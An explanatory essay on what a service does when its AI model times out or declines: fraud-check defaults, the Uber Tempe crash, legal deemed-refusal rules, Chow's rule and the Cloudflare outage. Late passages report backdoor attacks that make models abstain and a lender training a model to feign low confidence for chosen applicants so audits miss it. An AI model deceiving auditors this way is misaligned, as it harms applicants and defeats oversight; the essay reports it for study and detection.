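Suppose an insurer's language model judges 1,000 claims. It answers 900 of them quickly and gets 95% right. The other 100 take much longer, and it gets 60% of those right. Without a time limit, it is right on 855 + 60 = 915 claims, or 91.5%. The insurer then adds a timeout that cuts off the 100 slow claims and refuses them by default. The model's accuracy on the claims it answers rises to 95%, but if 30 of the slow claims deserved refusal, the service as a whole is right on 855 + 30 = 885 claims, or 88.5%.

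The insurer would report accuracy 3.5 percentage points higher, even though the service its customers got was 3 points worse. The timeout would have been worthwhile if the default had been right on more than 60 of the slow claims, but the model's reported accuracy would still have been 95%.

### Do difficult cases take longer?

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their response time can depend heavily on the difficulty of the problem. Researchers measure the length of these answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

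Several recent studies found that wrong answers tend to be longer. In *Medmarks* (2026), reasoning models of different sizes and from different companies typically wrote more on medical questions they got wrong. *MolecularIQ* (2026) tested models on questions about the structure of molecules, and its ten best models wrote much longer responses to questions they failed on every try than to questions they always got right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what people in a story know and believe. Errors clustered among the extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three question sets and least clearly on the least complex.

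The tests' length limits may explain part of the pattern. Medmarks capped responses at 32,000 tokens, and one model, Mirothinker 1.5 30B, reached the cap in 13% of its evaluations. A model that reaches the cap may not have given a final answer. If the benchmark counts such a response as wrong, the cap itself creates some long wrong answers. A timeout in a live service has a similar effect, but it limits seconds instead of tokens.

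*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) separates the difficulty of a question from the length of a particular attempt by comparing the length of each of many attempts at the same question with the average length of the correct ones. On questions the model could solve only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below that average and fell for attempts much longer or shorter. On easy questions, even long attempts were nearly always right, and on the hardest ones, attempts of any length were mostly wrong. A timeout that cuts off a long attempt at an easy question therefore throws away an answer that would probably have been correct. A retry might finish sooner, since length varies between attempts.

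In other results, wrong answers were not longer. *KAIO* (2025), a set of difficult questions in Korean, found no statistically detectable difference in length between right and wrong answers for most models, but for two models the right answers were longer. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when right and 5,532 when wrong, and Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570. If a server produced 100 tokens a second, GPT-5's average right answer would take 88 seconds and its average wrong answer 55, so a 60-second timeout would cut off the right answer and accept the wrong one.

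Models may also stop early on problems that are far too hard for them. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty. The average length of failed attempts fell from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the easiest level, though, failed attempts were longer than successful ones, as in the medical and chemical results.

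So there is fair evidence that, on many kinds of question, a reasoning model's slowest answers are wrong more often than the rest. An operator can't assume that this holds for a particular model and task. The studies measured tokens on test questions, while a live service also has queues and network delays unrelated to difficulty. They also measured whether the model was wrong, not whether the case was dangerous. The increase from 218 frauds to 380 in the payment example depends on timed-out payments being fraudulent more often, which none of these studies tests.

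### Cases that keep and cases that change

So far the examples have assumed that a case stays the same while the model works. This is roughly true of a loan application. The applicant's income and debts will be much the same tomorrow, so a bank whose model is down can hold the application overnight and get as good an answer as it would have got today, although the applicant may lose the house to another buyer because of the delay.

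A car in traffic, by contrast, covers more than 19 metres each second at 70 kilometres an hour, and the people and vehicles around it move too, so an answer that arrives a second late is based on outdated positions. The system also can't set the case aside while it waits, and even stopping has dangers, as stalled robotaxis show.

Medical decisions fall somewhere in between. A model's check of a routine scan for slow-growing tumours can usually wait until the afternoon. A model that warns nurses when a patient's blood pressure and breathing suggest sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has to respond much sooner. If its answer is an hour late, the measurements are an hour old and the infection has had another hour to spread. Running the model again on the old measurements would only assess the patient's condition as it was an hour ago.

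One model output can belong to both kinds of case, as with the card authorization and the shipment of the shoes. The operator needs to know how long each action can wait before the options get worse. In Sakharov's inequality, every wait uses up part of the time available, and a fast-changing case may have hardly any to spare.

### One second in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software contained a deliberate one-second wait. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the wait worked.

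The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, its software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. After each switch, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. For most of that time it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, with the car travelling at 43.2 mph (70 km/h), the software predicted that she would be fully in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. It classed this as an emergency, meaning that avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than its normal limits allowed. Uber's design then called for one second of "action suppression", during which the software held back from braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took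 over. The software did not alert the operator when this second began.

Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the wait because of false alarms. Software that brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there can also cause a crash. But the default action during the wait was to carry on, and the car, already slowing a little for a planned turn, covered nearly 19 metres. When the one-second wait ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the car was doing 40.5 mph. The software then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

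The wait did not by itself cause her death. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. If it had braked immediately, within the software's limits on braking force and how suddenly that force could build up, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, assuming she stayed in its path. The design also ruled out maximum braking when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Without the suppression, the software would therefore probably have started the same gradual slowdown and sounded the same alert one second earlier.

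The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was visually distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, so the design relied on her to act during a second that the software didn't alert her to.

After the crash, Uber first shortened the suppression period and then removed it. It also let braking build up four times as fast and allowed the car to brake hard even when this could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25, so the report doesn't show how many false alarms the suppression period had prevented at higher speeds. In a simulation by Uber, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds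 before the original impact and braked in time. Better recognition and prediction made the larger difference in the simulation because they gave the car more than three extra seconds to act.

With action suppression, unlike an ordinary timeout, the software already had an answer, "bicycle in the path", but waited before acting on it. The effect was the same as if the answer had come a second late. A service that asks a model to double-check its own alarms, or that requires two alarms in a row before it reacts, has the same kind of wait.

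### When the answer arrives after the default

After a timeout, the service stops waiting, but the model may keep running. Suppose the fraud check approves the €60 payment by default after 200 milliseconds, and 150 milliseconds later the model returns a fraud probability of 0.97. The authorization has already gone out, and the service can discard the score, store it, or try to use it.

Discarding a late answer would waste useful information. The shop could still cancel the order before the shoes leave the warehouse, and the bank could block the card's next payment. These are new actions, and each needs its own check that it is still possible and still makes sense. When conditions change quickly, it often fails that check. An instruction to swerve left that arrives half a second late may steer the car toward someone who has since moved there. Software in a car should timestamp every answer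 and ignore those that are too old.

A wrongful refusal is harder to correct. Suppose the service fails closed and the customer's card is declined, so they buy the shoes with another one. Then the late score arrives and shows that the first payment was fine. If the shop's software revives the first order, the customer gets two pairs of shoes and two charges.

The shop has acted twice because two parts of its process each treated the case as open. The same can happen when a service holds a case for a person. The insurer's model takes too long over a claim, so the software passes the claim to an employee, who pays it. The model's approval then arrives and triggers a second payment. The insurer can prevent this by having the claims database accept a decision only if the claim doesn't already have one. The database has to check and write in a single step, or two programs could both find the claim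 undecided and pay it. The second decision goes into the record as information and triggers no action.

That protection isn't enough when the model can take actions itself. For example, a customer-service agent might be a language model with permission to issue refunds. The service calls it, gets no response for 30 seconds, and hands the customer to an employee. The agent may have done nothing, or it may have sent the refund just before the connection failed. The employee can't tell which from the timeout alone, and cancelling the call won't reverse a refund. If every refund carries an identifier for the customer's complaint, and the payment system accepts only one refund per identifier, the employee can safely send it again. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends this property, called idempotency, for retries. Here it applies to a person and a model instead of two calls from the same program.

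### What the data leave out

The service usually stores a payment's features and model score with the decision, but if the call to the model times out, the code that stores them may never run. Even if the bank knows how many payments timed out, it needs their details to find out whether they were unusual.

The most useful record contains the data as they stood at that moment, the reason the model returned no answer, the default action, and the late score if one arrives. The bank can later run the model on those data without a time limit to find out how many of the timed-out payments the model would have flagged. It needs the original data because a count of payments in the last hour, for example, will be different if the bank computes it the next morning.

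The bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent, which is called the outcome label, from what happens after the decision and not from a score computed later. The default action affects what happens. If the service fails open, defrauded customers eventually complain, so the bank learns about most of the frauds it let through. If it fails closed, the payment never takes place, so nobody complains of fraud and the bank can't tell a thief from an honest customer who gave up. The bank therefore can't calculate from its own records how many of its default refusals were wrong, a number that appears in the identity at the start of this section. It could estimate that number with the model's later scores, but the estimate would inherit the model's errors on these cases. It could also phone a random sample of the refused customers.

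The gaps carry over into the next model. Banks train fraud models on past payments, and a program that collects the training data may drop every payment without stored features. In the example where 2% of timed-out payments are fraudulent, this would remove only 1% of payments but 10% of frauds. The next model would learn least about the kind of fraud that its predecessor never scored. Testing the new model on data with the same gap wouldn't reveal the problem.

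### When an official misses the deadline

Public authorities miss deadlines too, and the law often specifies what their silence means. ACA-Europe, an association of the highest administrative courts in the European Union, distinguishes a negative model, in which silence counts as refusal, from a positive model, in which it counts as approval. Most legal systems use both, with exceptions.

The European Union's Services Directive (*Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006), which is still in force, uses the positive model for permits to provide services, such as opening a hair salon. Under Article 13(4), a permit counts as granted if the authority doesn't respond in time. Member states may arrange things differently where this is justified by overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties.

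Article 13 also requires the authority to set a reasonable period for its decision and publish it in advance. The period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents, so an incomplete application can't be approved by default. If the matter is complex, the authority may extend the period once, for a limited time, and must give its reasons before the original period ends. When it acknowledges the application, it must state the deadline and, if applicable, that silence will mean approval.

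This default conflicts somewhat with Article 9 of the directive. That article allows a permit requirement only if a less restrictive measure wouldn't achieve its purpose, in particular because an inspection afterwards would come too late to be effective. Approval by silence lets a business start without the advance check that justified the requirement. The public-interest exception can resolve this for dangerous activities, but only if a member state uses it.

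The United States applies the negative model to Medicare Advantage, in which private health plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many treatments need the plan's approval beforehand. CMS (2024), the federal agency that runs Medicare, gave plans seven calendar days to decide standard requests and 72 hours to decide urgent ones. A request counts as urgent if the standard wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover.

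Under the federal regulations in *Requirements Applicable to Certain Integrated Dual Eligible Special Needs Plans*, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile as they stood in May 2025, a plan's failure to give timely notice of its first decision counts as a refusal, which the patient may appeal. The patient must first ask the plan to reconsider. If the plan misses that deadline too, this counts as a second refusal, and the plan must automatically send the file to an independent reviewer, within 24 hours in urgent cases. A patient who doesn't appeal after the first missed deadline therefore gets no independent review.

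A refusal by silence also avoids requirements that apply to an ordinary refusal. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable professional must review the request, and the plan's notice must state the specific reasons. When the deadline passes without a decision, the patient can be refused without a physician's review or a stated reason. A payment that times out likewise has the effect of a decision without the same quality control. Plans that combine Medicare with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, must at least send a notice on the day the time runs out and explain the patient's right to appeal.

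Jerry Penso, the president of the American Medical Group Association, wanted missed deadlines to count as approval. According to HFMA, an association for finance staff in health care, CMS declined and noted that a missed deadline generally counts as a refusal open to appeal. That position is defensible because a plan can't take back an operation, and approval by silence would commit it to paying for treatment that may be useless or harmful. But patients then bear the delay, when they are ill and may not know that they can appeal, while the plan keeps its money. Fines for persistent lateness, which HFMA mentions, would have to exceed what the plan gains by delaying.

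The Services Directive presses the authority to decide on time, because it loses its chance to refuse if it is slow. The general question, in software as well, is whether the party that controls the delay benefits from the default. A payment company that earns a fee on every cleared payment, bears none of the fraud losses and has a fraud check that fails open would make more money by shortening the timeout, without changing the fraud model or its threshold.

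## How should the default action be chosen?

An operator usually chooses the default action before it knows which cases the model will leave unanswered or how many of them will be bad, but it can still estimate the average loss from each option. The options are to allow the case, refuse it, hold it until the model recovers, ask a person to decide, use the last good version of the model or data, or use a fallback model.

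### Allow or refuse

Let p be the share of bad cases among those the model left unanswered. Let L be the cost of letting a bad case through and R the cost of refusing a good one. If the service allows every unanswered case, only the bad ones do damage, so the average cost per case is p × L. If it refuses them all, only the good ones suffer, and the average cost is (1 − p) × R. The service should therefore allow when

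p × L < (1 − p) × R

Suppose that refusing a good payment costs $10, including the lost fee and the customer's trouble, and that accepting a fraudulent one costs the full amount of the payment.

| Payment | p | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.5% | $0.25 | $9.95 | allow |
| $5,000 | 0.5% | $25.00 | $9.95 | refuse |
| $50 | 20% | $10.00 | $8.00 | refuse |

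By the same inequality, the bank should allow payments below R × (1 − p) / p, which is $1,990 when p is 0.5% and $40 when p is 20%. A programmer can add this limit to the payment software in one line, and it works without the model.

The limit is very sensitive to p. At the European bank from the earlier examples, 0.08% of all payments are fraudulent, which would put the limit at about $12,500. But the payments that time out may not be typical, and if 0.5% of them are fraudulent, that limit is more than six times too high.

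The rule also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that the bank never recovers stolen money. It uses one value of p for payments of every size, although thieves may prefer large ones. It adds up the costs of cases as if they were independent, but refusing 29,000 payments in ten minutes could overwhelm the bank's call centre and make each refusal more expensive.

The assumption that matters most is that refusing a good payment costs a flat $10. If it cost 2% of the payment instead, the amount would cancel out of the inequality, and the bank should allow payments of every size when p is below about 2% and refuse them all when p is higher. An operator therefore needs to know how the cost of a refusal grows with the size of the case before setting a limit by amount.

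### Adding the other options

Suppose holding a payment until the model recovers costs the bank $2, and the model then judges it perfectly. The bank should still allow the $50 payment when p is 0.5%, because allowing it costs only 25 cents. Holding is the cheapest option whenever allowing and refusing would each cost more than $2. The bank should therefore hold the $50 payment when p is 20%, and the $5,000 payment when p is anywhere between 0.04% and 80%.

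No model or person judges perfectly, so the full comparison needs error rates. If an option misses a share m of the bad cases, refuses a share f of the good ones and costs d per case in delay and work, its expected cost is

d + p × m × L + (1 − p) × f × R

| Default action | m (bad cases missed) | f (good cases refused) | d (delay and work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 0 | none |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 | none |
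| Hold until the model recovers | the model's usual rate | the model's usual rate | the wait |
| Ask a person | the person's rate | the person's rate | the wait and the person's time |
| Use the last good version | usually rises as the version ages | usually rises as the version ages | little |
| Use a fallback model | the fallback's rate | the fallback's rate | little |

A fallback model can be worse than allowing or refusing every payment. Suppose it misses half the frauds and refuses 2% of good payments, and p is 0.5%. On a $50 payment it costs about 32 cents on average, against 25 cents for allowing, because its false alarms cost more than the frauds it stops. On a $5,000 payment it costs $12.70, against $9.95 for refusing. The model is the cheapest option only for payments between about $80 and $3,900.

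Operators often can't estimate the cost of holding a case, but they know how many cases their staff can handle. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this situation, where a classifier can pass on cases only as fast as somebody can process them. If the bank's analysts can review 60 of the 29,000 payments that arrive during an outage, they should review those for which both allowing and refusing are expensive. In the example with p at 0.5%, the saving from a hold grows with the payment amount up to $1,990 and then stays level, so the 60 should be payments of about that size or larger.

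### When people know that the check is down

In the third row of the first table, p has risen to 20%. Something similar happened in October 2013, when a system failure in several US states disabled the balance check on the electronic cards that people on low incomes use to buy food. According to CBS News' *EBT benefit card glitch sparks Walmart shopping sprees in Louisiana*, Walmart's headquarters told its stores to keep accepting the cards so that families could get food. Shoppers at two Louisiana stores then bought as much as they could carry. When the spending limits came back, they left dozens of loaded carts in the aisles.

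The state reviewed the transactions of 12,000 recipients. The Louisiana Department of Children and Family Services' *DCFS Announces Initial Disqualifications Stemming from SNAP EBT Outage* reports that the worst 500 had tried to spend $315,386 that they did not have, or about $630 each. These were benefit recipients, so the figures show that p can jump without any organised crime. They don't give a value for p, because the 500 were only the most extreme cases.

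Walmart could instead have used an emergency procedure that allowed sales of up to $50 per cardholder (Kim, 2013). If every shop had done so, the 500 cardholders could have taken at most $25,000, and families could still have bought some food.

The default can change p, the share of payments that are fraudulent, because allowing payments during an outage can attract more fraud. Suppose 1,000 payments of $50 arrive during an outage, five of them are fraudulent, and refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $10. Allowing them all costs $250 and refusing them all costs $9,950. The two costs are equal if allowing payments attracts 194 extra frauds, which raises p to 16.7%. If it attracts 244, p is 20% and the bank should refuse.

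Once the bank refuses payments by default, the offenders leave and p drops back to 0.5%. If the bank's software updates the default from the latest p, it will allow payments again and the offenders will return. The bank should instead set the default from the p it expects while allowing payments.

Choosing a default is harder when an attacker can cause the failure. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate that vouches for its identity. Browsers used to ask the authority that issued the certificate whether it had been revoked, and accepted the certificate if no answer came. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on ImperialViolet, the blog of Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explains that this gave almost no protection. An attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to use a revoked certificate, and can then usually block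 the check as well.

Most failed checks were harmless. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page, for instance, may block all other traffic, including the check. The average p was therefore low, so the simple rule would have favoured allowing. With that default, however, the check stopped hardly any of the attackers it was meant to stop. Refusing was also impractical, because it would have broken those login pages and let an outage at one authority cut off every site that used its certificates. In a later post, ImperialViolet (2014) called allowing "the only viable answer" and also "completely useless".

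The solution was to stop depending on a live revocation check. Chrome's developers planned to send browsers a list of important revocations in advance, so that an attacker would have to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a fuller version, in which Firefox stores revocation data on the user's computer and refreshes it every 12 hours. When an attacker controls whether a check gets an answer, a design like this is worth looking for before comparing the harms of allowing and refusing.

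Attackers can also target services that hold cases. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that an adversary can make a model abstain and so push most of the work onto the fallback. *ConfGuard* (2026) points out that such an attack is easy to notice, unlike one that changes the model's verdicts, but that it overloads the people who receive the cases.

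### The case for refusing by default

Many security engineers would start with refusal as the default. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it ten years earlier. They argue that users report a design mistake sooner when it wrongly refuses access than when it wrongly allows it. The designers of a large system will also overlook some files, which are safer if the system refuses access by default.

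This argument is weaker for outages. An operator that counts its undecided cases will notice an outage within minutes under either default, so refusing does little to help detect it. An outage also applies the default to every case at once rather than to one forgotten file.

Complaints are also a less reliable signal for some decisions than others. A customer whose card fails at the till knows at once that something is wrong. A loan applicant who is refused because the model timed out may assume that the bank considered the application and rejected it. Someone who can't buy medicine will certainly complain, but still goes without it. Refusing by default works best where the person affected can see the mistake and the operator can easily correct it.

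Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. They also list denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information. If a fraud check refuses everybody whenever it is overloaded, an attacker can easily deny customers the use of their money by overloading it.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also discusses an alternative, which is to let some violations happen but record them reliably. According to the paper, this rarely suits computers, because a clever intruder can alter the records. It suits card payments better, since a thief who uses a stolen card can't normally edit the victim's bank statement. Recording doesn't help if the harm can no longer be repaired by the time someone reads the record.

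The emergency exit from the first section combines these ideas. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* uses an exit door with an alarm to illustrate fail-safe defaults. The door keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. Entering and leaving have different consequences, so they get different defaults. The alarm discourages people from using the exit for convenience.

### Chow's rule for declining to answer

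In 1970, C.-K. Chow studied the related question of when a classifier should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule in general form. The classifier computes the expected loss of its best available answer and declines if that loss is greater than the loss from declining.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers, with a loss of 1 for either kind of mistake and a loss of 0.2 for declining to answer. It should then answer only if it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the exact probability often doesn't matter, because the classifier should answer whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

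Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has none. A classifier choosing between two answers should never decline if declining has a loss above 0.5, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time and so has an expected loss of 0.5 or less. For example, if a hospital's classifier gives a 65% probability that a patient is developing sepsis, its answer has an expected loss of 0.35. The classifier should decline if a doctor can see the patient right away and the loss from declining is 0.2. If the only doctor is in surgery and the delay raises that loss to 0.6, it should answer, even though the probability is still 65%.

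The expected loss from declining is the expected loss from the default action that follows. An engineer who sets this value once, when many doctors are available, will have the wrong threshold on a busy night. If the service refuses every case on which the model declines, declining is the same as refusing, and the rule reduces to comparing allowing with refusing, using the model's own probability in place of p.

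A model that has timed out gives no probability, so the operator can't apply Chow's rule case by case and must use p for the whole group of unanswered cases. Applying the rule to a group gives the range from 0.04% to 80% within which the bank should hold a $5,000 payment. Even when a model answers, its probabilities are only estimates, but Chow's rule is optimal only with exact ones. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises this objection and instead limits how many cases the classifier may decline.

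Franc and colleagues examine two ways to decide when a classifier should decline a case without first specifying how bad declining is. The operator can set a maximum error rate on answered cases and have the classifier answer as many as possible within it, or set the share of cases it must answer and minimise the errors among them. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, with a threshold on expected loss. This helps a hospital that can't put a number on an hour's delay, although any threshold it uses still implies one. If its model declines whenever the expected loss exceeds 0.1, the hospital is treating an hour's delay as a tenth as bad as a mistake.

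### When nobody knows p

A new service has no history from which to estimate p, and an old one may have a kind of outage it hasn't had before. But a rough range is often enough. For a $50 payment, allowing and refusing cost the same when p is 16.7%. If the bank is confident that p is between 0.1% and 5%, it can allow the payment without a more precise estimate.

For a $5,000 payment the break-even point is 0.2%, which lies inside that range. Refusing is safer because the bank would lose less if it chose wrongly. If it allows the payment and p turns out to be 5%, it loses about $240 more per payment than it would by refusing. If it refuses and p turns out to be 0.1%, it loses about $5 more than it would by allowing.

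A bank that assumed nothing about p would have to compare worst cases. Allowing $50 payments leads to a loss of $50 each if all of them are fraudulent, while refusing them leads to a loss of $10 each if all of them are honest. To minimise the worst-case loss, the bank would refuse every payment above $10. This is absurd for ordinary shopping, because it would certainly harm thousands of honest customers to avoid a situation that is hardly credible. Worst-case reasoning makes more sense when a single bad case could do irreparable damage.

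### Harm that nobody can undo

The expected-cost rule treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. An operator can reasonably reject that equivalence if the larger loss would bankrupt it, and has even more reason to if people would die. It can instead cap the total it might lose during an outage, or rule out certain actions unless a check has succeeded.

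Refusing is often the option the operator can reverse. Suppose an AI agent asks to delete a customer's records and the model that screens its actions times out. If the service refuses, the agent can ask again in ten minutes, whereas the deletion may be final. But sometimes refusing does the permanent damage. The Princess Marijke lock complex in the Netherlands, between the Rhine and a canal to the port of Amsterdam, has a safety system that accounts for such a case. The system has no trained model, but its controller must also decide what to do when a check fails.

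*A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke lock complex* (Groote and Volk, 2025) specifies precisely how the complex's controller should behave, including when parts fail. The complex has a movable flood barrier, which is normally open to ships and closes when the Rhine is high. An interlock, a rule that blocks an action until a condition holds, prevents the barrier from moving until the traffic lights are red, so that no ship sails into it.

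In Groote and Volk's specification, the barrier may open only if the controller has set the lights to red and sensors confirm that they show red. To close the barrier, the controller must still have set the lights to red, but it does not check the sensors, so the barrier can close even if the lights are broken or still green. Groote and Volk made this exception so that one failed light can't leave the land behind the barrier open to flooding. They accept that a ship might approach the closing barrier under a green light, because a flood would be worse.

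The exception applies only to closing, and it waives only the confirmation. The command to turn the lights red is still required. Other failures still block movement. If a sensor that compares the water levels on the two sides of a lock gate fails, the controller treats the levels as unequal and keeps the gate shut. The barrier also cannot move in emergency mode, although the operator can end the emergency, set the lights to red and then close the barrier.

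Groote and Volk worked mainly from public information, so the software that runs the real lock may behave differently. They checked 53 requirements against their specification and corrected several oversights. An earlier published design did not consider broken parts. It also left out the rule against moving the barrier in emergency mode, and its automatically generated controller could start the barrier's motors during an emergency.

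A hospital could write a similar exception for a drug cabinet that uses a model to spot suspicious withdrawals. If the model is down, the cabinet could still release adrenaline to a nurse with a valid badge, but keep opioids locked until a second nurse confirms the withdrawal. The exception would waive only the model's check, and only for drugs such as adrenaline.

### Different cases and longer outages

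A single default for all cases is easy to program but usually wastes money or does avoidable harm. When the model is down, the service often still has the transaction amount, the type of shop and the customer's history, and it can use them to choose between defaults.

Sweden has adopted such a scheme for card payments. According to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*, most adult cardholders have been able to buy food, medicine and fuel in shops during communication failures of up to seven days since 1 July 2026. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, negotiated the arrangement with banks, card networks and retailers. The card's chip approves the purchase, and the terminal stores the transaction until the connection returns.

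According to the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), card networks are to let shops accept offline purchases up to a limit of at least 2,000 kronor (roughly €200), with the issuing bank bearing the risk. The chip also limits total offline spending. This limit should cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases, and it resets when the card next gets an online approval. The customer needs the physical card and its PIN, and the terminal must always try to reach the bank first.

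The restriction to essential goods selects purchases with a high R. The limit per purchase caps L, and the PIN should lower p because a thief with only the card can't pay. The limit on the total prevents a customer from getting around the per-purchase limit by splitting one large purchase into many small ones.

The total also makes the default change over time. As an outage continues, each card uses up its allowance and moves from approval to refusal, without anyone having to know how long the outage has lasted. This protects the banks, but a household that reaches its limit on the sixth day can no longer buy food by card, just when it may have run out of cash.

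The costs of both mistakes change during an outage. A refusal in the first few minutes may cost very little, because the customer can try again. By the next day it may mean going without dinner. Meanwhile offenders learn that the check is down. With invented but plausible numbers, the limit on the amount rises and then falls:

| Stage of the outage | Cost of refusing a good payment | p | Allow payments below |
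|---|---|---|---|
| First five minutes | $1 | 0.5% | $199 |
| After an hour | $10 | 0.5% | $1,990 |
| Next day, when offenders know | $40 | 20% | $160 |

The cost of holding cases also changes, since a queue that costs $2 a case in the first hour costs more once it is a day long. An operator should therefore decide in advance when to switch from one default to another. Walmart's store employees in Louisiana had to phone headquarters for instructions while customers were at the tills.

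### Who pays for the mistake

So far R and L have included everybody's costs, but the operator that chooses the default may consider only its own. Suppose a customer makes a $500 payment when p is 0.5%, so allowing it has an expected cost of $2.50. Refusing a good payment costs $10, of which the bank bears $1 and the customer and the shop bear $9. The bank compares $2.50 with its own expected cost of about $1 and refuses the payment. If it counted everybody's costs, it would compare $2.50 with $9.95 and allow the payment.

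Contracts and regulations can change who bears these costs. In the Louisiana outage, the shops had to pay for purchases that exceeded the customers' benefits, so Walmart bore the cost of its decision to allow purchases. If it had refused them, most of the harm would have fallen on families without food. According to The Hagstrom Report's *EBT glitch did not add to government costs*, most of the companies that process benefit cards have contracts with the states that set a "stand-in" amount for outages, which settles the question in advance.

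Under Sweden's scheme, the bank that issued the card bears the risk of an offline purchase within the limit. This leaves shops with little reason to be careful, since they get their money whether or not the customer can pay. The agreement therefore calls for retailers to prevent abuse and to set their terminals to try online approval first. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025) had listed abuse and the division of credit risk among the issues still to resolve.

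An operator can also exploit a default that looks cautious. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid lending to a certain group. Instead of rejecting these applicants, it labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a review so burdensome that many give up, so regulators see fewer rejections. The paper shows that a lender could train a model to report low confidence for chosen applicants while still predicting their outcomes correctly, so an accuracy audit would find nothing wrong.

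One proposed way to detect artificially lowered confidence is for an auditor to compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right on a set of reference cases. If the model reports 60% confidence for a group but is right 95% of the time, something has lowered its confidence. Cryptographic proofs let the auditor confirm that the scores come from the model in use, without seeing its internals.

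A lender could get a similar result from timeouts without changing the model. It could give applications from certain districts a shorter time limit, or send them to a slower server, and then refuse or delay the ones that time out. Those cases have no confidence score for an auditor to examine. The auditor would need to know what fraction of each group's applications went undecided and what happened to those applications afterwards. The lender can supply this information only if it records default actions separately from the model's decisions.

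## When should a service keep using its last good model or data?

A service that loses its newest model or data often still has the previous version. If it keeps using that version, which is called failing stale, it can continue to judge cases individually instead of allowing or refusing them all. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's bot-detection software received a bad file minutes after a good one, but it was not programmed to keep using the good one. Many websites returned errors for about three hours, until engineers manually restored an old file.

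### A file with too many features

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a model to score how likely each request to a customer's website is to come from a person rather than a program. The model relies on a feature file, which lists the traits to consider. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the model can respond to new kinds of bots.

In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the company's chief executive traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The program that builds the feature file queried a table's columns by table name, without specifying the database. Before the change, the query returned results from only one database. The new permissions also made an underlying copy of the table visible, so the results contained duplicates.

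Cloudflare's servers reserve memory for at most 200 features, and the model was using about 60. The new file had more than 200. Prince says the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite explain the count, since twice 60 is only 120. The code that read the file could not handle more than 200 features, so it crashed.

The permission change spread gradually across the database's machines. Each rebuild produced a good or a bad file depending on which machine answered the query, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes how a test of one site could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Eventually every machine had the new permissions, so every new file was bad.

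| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:20 | Websites begin to return errors (Prince's detailed timeline puts this at 11:28) |
| 11:31–11:35 | An automated test detects the problem, and engineers begin to investigate |
| 13:05 | Engineers switch two affected services to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers concentrate on restoring an earlier feature file |
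| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files, and a test with an old one succeeds |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic flows again |
| 14:40–15:30 | A backlog of logins, made worse by retries, slows the customers' control panel |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

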